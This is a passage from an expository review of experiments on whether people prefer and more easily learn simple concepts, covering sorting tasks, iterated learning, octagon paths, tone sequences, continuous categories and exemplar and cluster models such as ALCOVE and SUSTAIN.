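Several people required all four symbols, although two would have been enough. They had a reason to prefer this longer rule if they looked only at the positive examples. Sixteen boxes satisfy the two-symbol rule, and the positive examples were the only four of these that also have the other two symbols. A random draw of four boxes from the 16 would produce exactly that set with a probability of 1 in 1,820. The longer rule can therefore shorten the total two-part code by making the examples less surprising.

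### Sorting objects without labels

People have even more freedom when nobody labels the objects. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) asked students to divide ten drawings of animals into two equal groups in a way that seemed natural or sensible. The animals differed in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length, each of which had two values. There are 126 ways to split ten animals into two groups of five.

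Medin and his colleagues expected students to sort by family resemblance, putting similar animals together. Each group would then contain one typical animal and four others that each differed from it in a single feature. On average, an animal sorted this way has 9.6 matching features in total with the rest of its own group and 6.4 with the other group. When people sort by a single feature, the averages are 9.2 and 7.2, so the groups are less distinct.

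Every student in the first experiment nevertheless sorted by a single feature. Describing such a division takes only one literal, while describing the family-resemblance groups takes at least four.

The preference persisted when the task changed. With six features instead of four, 19 of 20 students still used just one. Telling students to use all the features made no difference. Another 50 students learned that the animals formed two genetically related groups and thought about how each feature might help an animal survive. All but one of them sorted by a single feature, even though some also knew which animal was the best example of each group.

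Medin and colleagues then gave each feature three values, so that no single feature could divide the 12 new animals evenly. Fourteen of 41 students still sorted by a single feature. Some of them put the short-tailed animals in one group and the long-tailed animals in the other, then assigned the medium-tailed ones by tiny differences in the drawings. Another 18 students started with one feature and used a second only for the animals left over. This behaviour matches the model in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting* (Ahn and Medin, 1989), in which people first search for a defining feature.

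The preference was weaker when students sorted descriptions of people, each with four personality traits. Only 17 of 40 sorted them by a single trait. Some of the others seemed to go by how likeable the people sounded. Just one sorted by family resemblance, using a stereotype.

Background knowledge also affected how people sorted. In one experiment, students sorted descriptions of eight patients, each with five symptoms. One symptom divided the patients into two equal groups on its own. The other four formed two pairs, and the symptoms in each pair always varied together. One pair, such as dizziness and earache, had an obvious medical link, while the other, such as a sore throat and a skin rash, did not. Of 38 students, 21 sorted by the linked pair, seven by the unlinked pair and four by the single symptom.

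Sorting by a pair of symptoms does not require a longer rule than sorting by one, because the two symptoms always vary together and either is enough to define the groups. Anyone who knows a patient's group also knows two symptoms instead of one, which shortens the description of the patients. Medin and his colleagues took the rarity of single-feature sorting here as evidence that people don't always choose the simplest strategy. The preference for the linked pair over the unlinked one is better evidence against a purely formal measure, because the two pairs have identical structure.

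Some students did sort by family resemblance when all the traits related to being introverted or extroverted. A quarter did so when the descriptions reused the same few words, and over 70% did when the wording varied. They explained their groups by contrasting people who would be "fun to be with" and people they would not take to a party. Being "fun to be with" is a single property that summarises four traits, so if it counts as a basic feature, these students also used a one-literal rule.

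### Turning answers into new examples

A single choice reveals little about a person's other preferences. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, therefore used people's answers to generate later examples. Participants saw two amoebas of the same species and chose which four of the eight possible amoebas made up the whole species. The screen showed all 15 sets of four that included the pair. The computer then drew two amoebas from the chosen set as the examples for a later choice.

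Each person completed ten rounds of six such chains. The chains started from concepts of the six Shepard types, and the researchers mixed in unrelated problems. Researchers call this method *iterated learning*. In many other experiments, each answer goes to a new person instead of back to the same one.

A small example shows why the chains should reveal people's priors. Suppose learners consider only two concepts, "red" with a prior of 80% and "big triangles and small circles" with a prior of 20%. Each concept has four members, and each learner passes on two randomly chosen members of the concept they believe.

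1. The concepts share two objects, the big red triangle and the small red circle. These make up one of the six pairs a learner might pass on.
2. Any other pair identifies the concept, so the next learner keeps it.
3. The shared pair fits both concepts, so the next learner chooses "red" with a probability of 80% and the other concept with a probability of 20%.
4. In each round, then, 1/6 × 20%, or about 3%, of the chains at "red" move to the other concept. Of the chains at the other concept, 1/6 × 80%, or about 13%, move to "red".
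5. These movements balance when four times as many chains are at "red". The proportions are then 80% and 20%, the same as the priors, wherever the chains began.

The argument depends on how learners choose. If they always picked the more probable concept, every chain would eventually reach "red" and stay there. A 51% prior on "red" would produce the same outcome as a 99% prior. Navarro, Perfors and colleagues note in *When extremists win* that choosing the most probable hypothesis exaggerates the prior in this way, and that the effect is stronger when each learner sees less data.

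Chains that pass between people also require everyone to have the same prior. In simulations by Navarro and colleagues, learners with the strongest biases had a disproportionate effect on the outcome, which did not match even the average prior. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, also says that outcomes match priors exactly only in restricted cases, and calls the effect of differences between learners an open question. This problem is less serious for Griffiths and colleagues because each of their chains stayed with one person, though they estimated a single prior for everyone.

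They estimated the prior from the choices, assuming that people choose each concept in proportion to its prior. In a second experiment, people saw three amoebas instead of two, which left only five possible concepts. The table gives the estimated probability of each type divided by the number of concepts of that type. If people had no preference, each of the 70 concepts would have a prior of 1.4%.

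| Type | Prior per concept, two examples | Prior per concept, three examples | Literals with "and", "or", "not" | Literals with xor added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.5% | 10.9% | 1 | 1 |
| II | 2.3% | 3.3% | 4 | 2 |
| III | 0.20% | 0.17% | 4 | 4 |
| IV | 0.15% | 0.10% | 5 | 5 |
| V | 0.33% | 0.26% | 6 | 3 |
| VI | 2.0% | 2.2% | 10 | 3 |

People strongly preferred one-feature concepts, as the preference claim predicts. But they also preferred type VI to types III, IV and V, even though type VI has by far the longest formula in the language without xor and is usually the hardest to learn. Griffiths and his colleagues suggest that type VI is hard mainly because people have to remember it. Their participants could see every option, and might have noticed that any two members of a type VI concept share exactly one feature.

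Adding xor to the language makes formula length a much better guide to these preferences. In both experiments, people preferred type I most, then type II, then types V and VI, then type III, and finally type IV, which matches the order of the lengths in the last column from shortest to longest. The same lengths predicted difficulty badly, so the language that best predicts choice may not be the one that best predicts difficulty. With only six types, the match could be a coincidence. Length also doesn't explain why the prior for a type VI concept was six to eight times as high as for a type V concept, since both have three literals.

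The chains behaved as the model predicted. With two examples, the proportions of the types settled within two or three rounds, whichever type a chain had started from. With three examples, the proportions changed more slowly and had not fully settled after ten rounds. The correlation between predicted and observed proportions was above 0.99 in both experiments. Because the priors came from the same participants' choices, this correlation mainly shows that people's preferences were consistent from one set of examples to the next.

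A more serious concern is that the researchers excluded people whose answers looked random, which removed 48 of 117 participants from the first experiment and 9 of 73 from the second. Many of them may have been inattentive, but the answers of people with no preference between simple and complex concepts would also look random. The results may therefore overstate how common the preference for simple ones is.

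When people learn rules from one another in a chain, a weak preference for simple rules can have a large effect. Culbertson and Kirby (2016) argue in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* that weak biases in learners may be enough to produce patterns found in nearly every language. Finding many simple rules in a language is therefore poor evidence that individual speakers strongly prefer them.

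### Ten dots and two shapes

Piasini and colleagues' experiment with dots and shapes measured how much people favour simplicity and how much they should. Participants treated the two shapes as flower beds and the dots as seeds, and judged which bed the flower was in. The computer chose either shape with equal probability, picked a random location within it, and scattered the dots around that location.

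If the dots are equally far from a single point and a line, the point is the better guess, because the flower could be in many places along the line and averaging over them counts against the line.

Four groups of about 50 people each saw a different pair of shapes. Each pair tested mainly one kind of complexity:

- **Dimensionality** is the number of directions in which the flower's location can vary. A line has one, and a point has none.
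- **Boundary** matters when the part of a shape nearest the dots is its end, because less of the shape is then close to them.
- **Volume** is the number of distinguishable locations in the shape, so a longer line has more of it.
- **Robustness** depends on how the shape curves near the dots.

The researchers estimated how strongly each kind of complexity affected people's choices, relative to the effect of distance. This sensitivity would be 0 if only distance mattered, and its ideal value for this task is 1.

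| Kind of complexity | Sensitivity when judging where the flower was | Sensitivity when judging which shape was closer |
|---|---|---|
| dimensionality | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| boundary | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| volume | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| robustness | 2.21 | 2.27 |

In the first task (the middle column), people reacted to all four kinds of complexity, but not equally. They penalised the line for its extra dimension almost five times as much as they should have, yet hardly penalised a shape for being longer. Piasini and his colleagues suggest that people give more weight to features that are easy to assess. People can easily see that one shape is a point and the other a line, but to take account of length they have to consider every possible location.

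Averaging alone would produce a sensitivity of 1, so it doesn't fully explain the high values for dimensionality and robustness. People may also prefer simple shapes. But the values are ratios, and they also rise when people pay less attention to distance. For these two kinds of complexity, people whose sensitivity was further from the ideal tended to respond less to distance, so part of the excess may come from difficulty with the task.

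Participants probably did not pick up the preference during the test. They learned their results only after each block of 100 trials, and an ideal observer who considered both complexity and distance would get only about five more trials right over the whole experiment than one who considered distance alone. But they had practised with feedback beforehand, and the instructions encouraged them to think about where the dots came from.

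A second experiment therefore changed the question. Another 201 people saw the same kinds of display, but had to say which shape was closest to the centre of the dots. Complexity is irrelevant to that question, so any preference for the simpler shape leads to mistakes. The preference persisted (right-hand column of the table). Only the sensitivity to dimensionality changed much, falling by about half but remaining well above zero.

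The displays don't force a learner to behave this way. Piasini and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on both tasks. The networks favoured simpler shapes when the task rewarded it, but had almost no such preference when the task was to find the closer shape.

One explanation is that people were unsure which part of a shape was closest, and so unintentionally averaged over several possibilities. If so, they were not acting on a belief that simple shapes are more common. The preference also differs from a preference for short rules, because a long line takes no more words to describe than a short one. People's sensitivity to dimensionality was measured with only a point and a line.

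### Likelier, or only easier?

People might choose a simple rule because they think it is more likely to be true, or because it is easier to think of, remember or use. Medin and his colleagues asked students to sort animals and told them there was no correct answer, so the students had no reason to think that sorting by a single feature was more likely to be right. They may just have found it easier to notice one feature and apply it consistently.

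Ease could also explain the preference for familiar symbols in the online experiment. One group solved a problem using symbols that had been useful in the previous problem, while another group needed different symbols. The first group was faster, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers removed five outliers.

The choices between sets of amoebas make some of these explanations less plausible. Every candidate was on the screen, so people did not have to think of the simple concepts or remember them, but they still chose those concepts far more often than expected by chance. Griffiths and his colleagues treat these choices as evidence of what people considered probable. But someone who picked the tidiest-looking set would have made many of the same choices.

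Probability and simplicity are easier to separate when people know how common the possible causes are. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. One disease causes both symptoms and affects one person in 1,000. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, and each affects one person in 20. If these two occur independently, one person in 400 has both, so the explanation with two diseases is 2.5 times as probable. Someone who still blames the single disease is choosing the simpler explanation over the more probable one.

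Tania Lombrozo and others have studied the preference for simpler explanations in adults and children. Piasini and colleagues cite this research as showing that the preference sometimes weakens when people have more evidence about probabilities. Researchers have interpreted this as the effect of a prior that favours simple explanations, since more evidence should reduce the influence of any prior. That would mean people treat simplicity partly as a sign of truth. However, people who like simple explanations because they are convenient might also give them up when the evidence against them is strong enough.

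How simplicity is measured matters for explanations as well as rules. One proposal counts only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. They could come from two unrelated diseases, or from an infection that causes two other conditions, one producing the fever and the other the rash. The infection explanation is more complex if every cause counts, because it has three causes rather than two. But it is simpler under this proposal, because only the infection is unexplained.

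## Does description length predict learning of sequences, shapes and continuous categories?

Counting literals measures the complexity of rules about a few two-valued features, but not that of a path, a melody or a category whose features vary by degrees. To test the simplicity principle on these, researchers must devise a new code for describing them, and the result depends partly on the code they choose.

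### A language for paths around an octagon

Amalric, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The language of geometry*, studied paths that visit the corners of a regular octagon. They described the paths in a small programming language in which each instruction gives the move from one corner to the next. The instruction +1 moves one corner clockwise, −1 one corner anticlockwise, and +2 two corners clockwise. Four more instructions reflect the current corner across a horizontal, vertical or diagonal axis, and another jumps to the opposite corner. A program can repeat a series of instructions exactly or with a change each time. For example, "repeat +2 four times" draws a square, and a program can run that whole instruction twice, starting the second square one corner further on.

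Romano, Salles and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian validation of grammar productions for the language of thought*, give the costs. Each instruction costs 2 units, and repeating something n times adds log n, rounded down. With logarithms to base 2, two paths of eight moves have these costs:

| Path | Shortest program | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| one corner clockwise each time | repeat +1 eight times | 2 + 3 = 5 |
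| irregular order of corners | eight separate instructions | 8 × 2 = 16 |

Amalric and colleagues report the same two values, although they give the two squares a description length of 8 and this rule gives 7. There are 5,040 orders for visiting all eight corners from a fixed starting corner. For 768 of them, no program is shorter than the plain list of moves.

In the first experiment, 23 French adults saw the first two corners of a path light up and clicked where they thought it would go next. They then predicted the corner after that, but if they had made a mistake, the computer first replayed the path from the beginning and corrected the error. Each path had 16 positions, so people went through the eight-corner patterns twice.

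Amalric and colleagues gave a shorter version to 47 French preschool children, most of them about five years old, in two experiments. They also gave it to 20 Munduruku, an Indigenous people in the Amazon, who had little schooling and whose language has few words for geometry. Only six were adults, and the rest were aged 10 to 14. The table shows error rates for most of the paths. The French children's figures come from the first experiment.

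| Path | Description length | French adults | Preschool children | Munduruku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one corner at a time | 5 | 2.5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| four parallel segments | 7 | 15% | 50% | 12% |
| four diagonals | 7 | 27% | 73% | 59% |
| two crosses | 7 | 27.5% | 81% | 78% |
| two arcs | 8 | 15% | 39% | 17% |
| two squares | 8 | 23.5% | 53% | 27% |
| two rectangles | 10 | 38% | 79% | 53% |
| irregular | 16 | 59.5% | 80% | 78% |

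Participants generally made more errors when the program was longer. The rank correlation between program length and errors, calculated for each participant and then averaged, was 0.75 for the French adults, 0.59 for the Munduruku and 0.51 for the children. Two simpler measures, the average distance between successive corners (0.60) and program length in a language without reflections (0.51), predicted the French adults' errors less well.

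### Do children and adults use the same instructions?

The code predicts errors poorly on some paths. The crosses and the parallel segments both have a description length of 7, but the Munduruku had error rates of 78% on the crosses and 12% on the segments. The children did no better on the crosses, diagonals and rectangles than on irregular paths.

The programs for the crosses and the diagonals both use the instruction to jump to the opposite corner. Amalric and colleagues suggest that the children and the Munduruku often did not use this instruction, and that the children also struggled with nested repetition (repetitions inside repetitions). They fitted a model in which the jump and nested repetition were each available only some of the time. In the best fit, the jump was available 18% of the time for the children and 26% for the Munduruku, and nested repetition was available 14% of the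 time for the children and 54% for the Munduruku.

This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the errors. A later analysis of the same data by Romano and colleagues also complicates it. They estimated the probability of each instruction from the paths people clicked, considering every program that produces a path instead of only the shortest. The jump to the opposite corner was slightly more probable for the children than for the adults (6% against 5%). Romano and colleagues argue that the two results need not conflict, since an instruction can be missing from the shortest programs and still appear in many longer ones. Even so, the conclusion that children lack an instruction depends on the method of analysis.

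The same method was better at rejecting arbitrary instructions. Romano and colleagues added 11 of them to the language, such as one that looks up the next corner in the digits of π, and the method assigned them all low probabilities.

The children's difficulties may have had more to do with memory than with geometry. Their error rate was about 73% even on an irregular pattern of only four corners, and the arcs, squares, rectangles and crosses all require keeping track of four positions. Showing another group of children the whole path twice beforehand did not help. The Munduruku did better than the children on most of the nested patterns, so people can evidently learn such patterns without much schooling.

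### Errors that follow the simplest pattern

The octagon task also tests the preference claim, because people must guess before the path is complete. The two-arc path begins with four neighbouring corners. The shortest program that fits these corners keeps moving one corner at a time, but the path then jumps to a reflected arc. At that point 91% of the adults' guesses were wrong, compared with 70% at the same point in irregular paths, and most of the errors continued the first arc.

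Amalric and colleagues modelled this with a learner who always predicts the next corner from the shortest program that fits the sequence so far, with some random error in judging program length. The model has one adjustable number, yet it fitted the adults' answers better than a baseline with a separate constant accuracy for each of eight paths. It also predicted where performance would drop. A habit of repeating the last move would produce the same mistake on the arcs, but it would not explain why the adults later learned where the path jumps.

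### From eight corners to two tones

Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2021), in *A theory of memory for binary sequences*, adapted the octagon language to sequences of two items, such as a low tone A and a high tone B. With only two items, a program needs just two instructions, "stay" and "change", plus repetition. Each instruction costs 2 units, and each digit in a number of repetitions costs 1. Two sequences of six tones can then have very different description lengths:

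| Sequence | Shortest program, starting from A | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ABBAAB | repeat "stay, change" three times | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| ABAAAB | stay; change twice; stay twice; change | 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 10 |

In this code, a sequence's length has little effect on its description length. AAABBB and AAABBBAAABBB both have a description length of 6, because their descriptions differ only in a repetition count, which is 2 for the shorter sequence and 4 for the longer one.

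Planton and colleagues ran five experiments, each with 18 to 32 people. Participants heard a sequence eight times, then listened to further repetitions and pressed a key when a tone was wrong. The researchers combined reaction times and missed errors into one score in milliseconds, where a higher score means worse performance. They also accounted for how rare each wrong transition was, because someone who knows only that A usually follows B can notice an exception without remembering the whole sequence.

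| Tones in the sequence | Sequences tested | Increase in score for each extra unit of description length |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 52 ms |
| 12 | 12 | 24 ms |
| 8 | 35 | 11 ms |
| 6 | 31 | 1 ms (not significant) |

The correlation between description length and the average score was 0.98 for sequences of 16 tones and a little over 0.6 for both 12 and 8 tones. The six-tone results exclude AAAAAA, which people can monitor without learning any order.

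Planton and colleagues suggest that people can hold about six tones in memory without compressing them, and compress only longer sequences. If they are right, people do not automatically store the shortest description of everything they learn.

Four of the 16-tone sequences are a particularly good test because they all have a description length of 6 but contain between 2 and 16 runs of identical tones. One alternates single As and Bs, another alternates pairs, a third alternates groups of four, and the last has eight As followed by eight Bs. People performed about equally well on all four, as the code predicts, whereas the first should be by far the hardest if difficulty depended on the number of runs.

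In the experiments with 12 and 16 tones, some of the wrong tones were new sounds that were not part of any sequence. People can detect these without knowing the sequence, but they reacted somewhat more slowly when the sequence was complex. With 16 tones, this slowing was about a tenth as large as for ordinary wrong tones. A small part of the effect of description length may therefore come from the extra attention that complex sequences require.

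### The shortest program is not always the one people find

Finding the shortest program is hard even in these small languages. The adults in the octagon experiment clicked 292 different paths, and Romano and colleagues found more than 159 million programs that produce them.

Planton and colleagues noticed that people found some sequences, most clearly ABBAABABBAAB, harder than expected from their description lengths. The short program for this sequence groups the tones as AB, BA, AB and so on, which splits the runs BB and AA that people hear. They therefore calculated a second description length, using only programs that never split a run. For ABBAAB, the new length is 9 instead of 5.

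The revised measure fitted the combined results better than the original and six other measures of complexity. As with Feldman's formulas, a description that people can easily find predicted difficulty better than the true minimum. But the researchers got the idea for the revision partly from the data they then used to test it. They had also chosen the 12-tone and 16-tone sequences with their own language in mind. To check for bias, they analysed the 6-tone and 8-tone sequences separately, because they had tested nearly every eligible sequence of those lengths. Their two measures still fitted better than the others.

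How much better description length predicts performance than its best rival depends on the analysis. The rival, *change complexity*, measures how much a sequence changes within all its parts. It correlated at 0.81 with average performance across all the sequences, compared with 0.82 for the original description length. Description length had a clearer advantage in analyses that allowed for differences between participants.

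In the fifth experiment, people learned the same sequences both as tones and as coloured patterns. Description length correlated with performance at 0.63 for the tones and 0.76 for the patterns. Sequences that were harder as tones were also harder as patterns (r = 0.85), which suggests that people represent both in a similar way, unless they silently name the coloured patterns and remember the words. The prediction errors for the two versions also correlated, at 0.73, so description length mispredicts performance on some of the same sequences in both.

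Researchers have built a similar language for drawing shapes. It resembles Logo, a programming language for children, and its simplest programs draw basic shapes found across human cultures. In two experiments, the length of the shortest program that draws a shape was a good predictor of how hard people found the shape to encode.

### Categories with continuous features

In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman applied a two-part code to features that vary by degrees. Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to land allied spaceships and destroy enemy ones. The ships varied in tube height and pod radius, each of which could take any of 1,000 values.

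The researchers divided the range of each feature into four parts, which gives a grid of 16 cells. A category consisted of any four cells. The cells of an easy category might form a single block, so that all the members have, say, a short tube and a small pod, while those of a hard category might be scattered over the grid. Each person played 12 five-minute games, each with a different category.

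The code describes a category with up to four rectangles. The ten possible rectangle sizes are equally probable, as are all positions within a size. A square block of four cells fits in nine positions, so it has a probability of 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90 and takes log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. A single cell fits in 16 positions and takes log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. Listing four scattered cells one by one would therefore take about 29.3 bits. Specifying a larger rectangle and then using the second part of the code to identify which of its cells belong to the category is sometimes shorter. The 12 categories took between 6.3 and 26.9 bits.

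People were worse at telling allies from enemies when the category had a longer description. Description length explained 38% of the variance in 168 scores, one for each player in each game. That is a respectable share, since the scores also reflect differences in skill between players.

Fass and Feldman also used the code to predict individual decisions. At each point in a game, they found the hypothesis that gave the shortest total description of the ships seen so far and used it to classify the next one. The correlations with people's decisions ranged from 0.05 to 0.51. All were statistically significant, but the lowest, for the category with the longest description, is too weak to suggest that people held the model's hypothesis. The code is better at predicting how hard a category is than what people think the category is.

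The rectangles' sides run parallel to the two features, which also builds in the assumption that learners judge tube height and pod radius separately. A diagonal strip, in which taller tubes go with larger pods (or smaller ones), takes 25 bits in this code. In a language with tilted strips, its description could be as short as that of a straight strip. Fass and Feldman acknowledge that the choice of language matters a great deal, but they did not compare their code with another.

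### How many bits does a grouping save?

Pothos and Chater (2002), in *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, wanted to predict how people group objects without labels. Their code describes how similar the objects are to one another, and a good grouping shortens this description.

One of their examples has ten dots on a page in two obvious clusters of five. The calculation has four steps:

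1. Ten dots have 45 distances between them. Stating which is shorter for every pair of distances takes (45 × 44)/2 = 990 comparisons, or 990 bits.
2. A grouping implies that every distance within a group is shorter than every distance between groups. Two groups of five contain 20 distances within groups and 25 between them, so the grouping settles 20 × 25 = 500 comparisons.
3. There are 511 ways to divide ten dots into two groups, so it takes about 9 bits to say which division is meant.
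4. If the grouping gets some comparisons wrong, the description has to correct them. Here there are no errors, so the grouping saves 500 − 9 = 491 bits.

Correcting even a few errors takes many bits. If 10 of the 500 comparisons were wrong, correcting them would take about 77 bits, and the saving would drop to 414 bits.

The method also determines the number of groups. Putting all ten dots into one group saves nothing, because there are no distances between groups. Giving each dot its own group also saves nothing. Many other models of grouping require the number of groups as an input, or must assume that each group has a particular statistical shape.

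Pothos and Chater applied the code to three more sets of ten dots. The best grouping saved 495 bits for a set with one large and one small cluster, 383 bits for a set with three clusters, and only 181 bits for a set with little structure. They predicted that people would choose groupings that save many bits, and would agree more when the best grouping saves more. There are 115,975 ways to group ten objects, so people are very unlikely to agree by chance. In the first of four experiments, participants drew curves around the dots they thought belonged together. Pothos and Chater report that all four experiments supported the model, but they note that the dot patterns are not evidence for it over Bayesian models that assume bell-shaped clusters, which should find the same groups.

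The code is also far from the shortest description of the dots. It treats all 990 comparisons as independent, but if one distance is shorter than a second and the second is shorter than a third, the first must be shorter than the third. Ranking the 45 distances settles every comparison in about 186 bits, fewer than the 499 that remain after the best grouping. Pothos and Chater deliberately left out this saving because people's judgements of similarity do not always form a consistent ranking, and they argue that the omission does not affect which grouping comes out best. The number of bits saved is therefore better understood as a score for comparing groupings than as the true description length of the data.

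### Completing a concept without feedback

In *Constructing concepts without feedback*, Doan and Vigo (2025) tested people on patterns that a similarity-based code handles badly. Participants saw three objects one after another and then chose which of the remaining five should come next. The objects were clocks or T-shirts with three two-valued features, so each choice completed a concept with four members. The researchers told participants that every problem had one correct answer, but never told them whether they were right.

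In one condition, with 48 people, the three objects were like a big red triangle, a big yellow triangle and a small red circle. 66% of choices added the equivalent of the small yellow circle, which completes a type II concept, "big triangles and small circles". In the other condition, with 46 people, the objects were like a big red triangle, a small red circle and a big yellow circle. 58% of choices added the equivalent of the small yellow triangle, which completes a type VI concept. Random choices would produce each result 20% of the time.

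The second result is hard to explain by formula length. The same three objects could also have become a type IV concept, which needs five literals, or a type V concept, which needs six. Most people instead chose type VI, which needs ten literals when written with "and", "or" and "not". Griffiths and colleagues had found a similar preference when people chose among whole sets of amoebas.

Pothos and Chater's model does no better if we measure similarity by the number of shared features and treat the four remaining objects as a second group. Any two members of a type VI concept differ in two features, while most pairs that cross the boundary differ in only one. The grouping implies 192 comparisons between similarities, and 144 of them are wrong, which is too many for the model to select it. The model would favour type IV, in which one object closely resembles the other three, but people almost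 never chose that completion. Doan and Vigo considered the model alongside a measure from Vigo's theory of invariance, and concluded that Vigo's theory accounts for the choices.

But people may not have noticed a concept at all. In both conditions, picking the value seen only once on each feature gives the most popular answer. In the second example, "small", "yellow" and "triangle" have each appeared once. Doan and Vigo discuss this sort of explanation, which they call a "minority rule", and point out that it predicts no difference between the two conditions. The conditions did differ in the first set of 48 problems, with 63% type II completions in one and 52% type VI completions in the other. In the second set, which used new objects, the figures were 70% and 66%, and the difference was no longer significant.

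The question may also have affected the answers, because asking what comes next in a series encourages people to look for a pattern, while asking them to group objects encourages them to look for resemblance. Doan and Vigo cite other studies of free grouping in which people grouped objects by one feature or two, depending on which grouping the simplicity model rated as more intuitive. The model may therefore explain grouping by resemblance well but pattern completion poorly.

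### One principle or several codes?

All these codes give shorter descriptions to more regular patterns, but they are built from different parts.

| Code | What it describes | Building blocks | A pattern it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amalric and colleagues | a path around an octagon | moves, reflections, repetition | an equilateral triangle |
| Planton and colleagues | a sequence of two items | stay, change, repetition | a sequence whose shortest program splits runs |
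| Fass and Feldman | a region defined by two continuous features | rectangles | a diagonal strip |
| Pothos and Chater | which objects are more alike | groups | an exclusive or |

Description lengths are not comparable across rows. A length of 7 for a path does not imply the same difficulty as 7 bits for a spaceship category, and no study here tried to predict difficulty in one domain from lengths measured in another. The experiments support the claim that description length predicts difficulty separately within each domain, using a code the researchers designed for that domain.

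Success in several domains is weaker evidence for a single principle if each new task gets a new code. The researchers chose building blocks they expected people to find natural, such as symmetries for an octagon and rectangles for a pair of features. The results for the crosses and diagonals show that this choice matters, since the same code worked much less well for people who apparently did not find one of its instructions natural.

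The strongest evidence for something more general is that a language designed for positions on an octagon also worked for tones. Planton and colleagues removed the instructions that sequences built from only two items don't need. The remaining language, which could still describe repetition and repetition inside repetition, predicted memory for both tones and coloured patterns. People may therefore have a general ability to compress repeated structure, even if they use different building blocks for places, sounds and objects.

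Even here, the two studies did not calculate description length in exactly the same way. Planton and colleagues base the length added by a repetition on the number of digits in the repeat count, and say the earlier study did the same. By that rule, the path that moves one corner clockwise each time would have a length of 3, but its published length is 5. Applying the rule might hardly change how the paths rank by length, but a single code for both tasks would have to assign lengths in the same way.

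## Can learners that store no explicit rules show the same pattern?

Each of these codes describes a pattern with explicit building blocks. But a learner might pick up regular patterns easily without storing any explicit rules. If the concepts that are hard for people are also hard for a model with no formulas, the order of difficulty alone can't show that people look for the shortest description.

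### Stored examples and shifting attention

ALCOVE, the model that fitted the 1994 learning curves best, stores the training objects and classifies each object by its similarity to them. Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, describes how it works:

1. The model calculates how similar the current object is to each stored one. For features that people can easily attend to separately, similarity = e^(−c(α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃)). Here d is 0 if the two objects match on a feature and 1 if they don't, α is the attention to that feature, and c sets how steeply similarity falls.
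2. Each stored object has a learned connection to each category. The model multiplies each similarity by the strength of the connection and adds up the results for each category.
3. The category with the higher total is the more probable answer. After feedback, the model adjusts the connections and the attention in the direction that reduces the error.

A simplified calculation shows why type I is easy for this model. Suppose the model attends equally to all features and each mismatch divides similarity by four. Under the rule "red", the big red triangle has a similarity of 1 to itself, 1/4 to each of two other red objects and 1/16 to the third, for a total of 1.56. Its similarities to the four yellow objects add up to 0.39, so 80% of the total similarity comes from its own category.

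In type VI, all three objects that differ from the big red triangle in one feature belong to the other category. The triangle's own category therefore contributes only 61%, so most of what the model learns about one object is wrong for that object's neighbours.

Attention widens the gap. In type I, the model can move all its attention to colour. If the total attention stays the same, a mismatch in colour now divides similarity by 64 and the other features have no effect, which raises the share to 98%. In type VI, every feature matters equally, so moving attention only makes things worse. The table gives the average share for each type:

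| Type | Equal attention | Best division of attention |
|---|---|---|
| I | 80% | 98% |
| II | 68% | 80% |
| III | 74% | 74% |
| IV | 75% | 75% |
| V | 69% | 71% |
| VI | 61% | 61% |

With the best division of attention, type II comes second and types III, IV and V are close together, as in the classic order. With equal attention, the order is I, IV, III, V, II, VI, the same order people showed with colours. The full model also learns connection strengths, so it can eventually master all six types.

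When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted ALCOVE to their colour experiment, the model fit best with the speed of attention shifts set to zero, and it then explained 94% of the variance in error rates. They had expected a value near zero for features that people can't easily attend to separately. Being able to vary this speed gives ALCOVE an advantage over formula length, which predicts the same order of difficulty whatever the objects look like.

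ALCOVE can weight one feature more heavily than another, but it can't weight a diagonal combination of two, so it predicts that categories with a diagonal boundary take longer to learn. People do tend to take longer to learn them. Fass and Feldman's code also predicts this difficulty, so a code and a similarity model can make the same prediction for different reasons.

But similarity doesn't explain everything people do. People who chose among complete sets of amoebas preferred type VI to types III, IV and V, although the members of type VI resemble one another least. People also easily learned that a light comes on when three switches are "all on or all off", which puts the two least similar settings in one category. Both results are easier to explain if people notice a pattern in the whole set.

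### Adding clusters after mistakes

In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis describe a model that stores clusters of similar objects. It starts with one cluster, assigns each object to the most similar cluster, and predicts that cluster's category. If the prediction is wrong, the model creates a new cluster centred on the object. For example, a model with one cluster for small birds and another for four-legged mammals will classify a bat as a bird, because bats are small and have wings. After feedback, it adds a cluster for the bat and then classifies similar bats as mammals.

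For type I, two clusters are enough, one for red objects and one for yellow. Type II needs about four, because big triangles and small circles are too different to share a cluster, and so are the two kinds of object in the other category. In type VI, objects in the same category never differ in just one feature, so the model needs almost one cluster per object. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the number of clusters predicts the order of difficulty of the six types.

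SUSTAIN does not represent concepts as formulas, but it still favors simplicity. One of its principles is "simple first", so it adds clusters only when simpler solutions fail. It also learns to attend to the most predictive features. Like people, it can miss a simple solution if the examples arrive in an unhelpful order, and no measure of the finished concept can predict this effect.

ALCOVE and SUSTAIN do less well on the 76 versions in Feldman's experiments. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, algebraic complexity and structural complexity each fit those data better than either model, so the models presumably explain less than the 42% of the variance that structural complexity explains. But the comparison may be unfair, because the models simulate learning from one object at a time, whereas Feldman's participants saw all the objects together for a few seconds.

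### Neural networks and the length of formulas

Fausto Carcassi and Jakub Szymanik compared networks with formulas on a much larger set of concepts in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*. They trained 25 small networks on each of the 65,536 categories possible with four features, or about 1.6 million networks. Each network had one input for each feature, two layers of 16 artificial neurons and one output for its confidence that an object belonged to the category. They measured learning effort as the average error throughout training.

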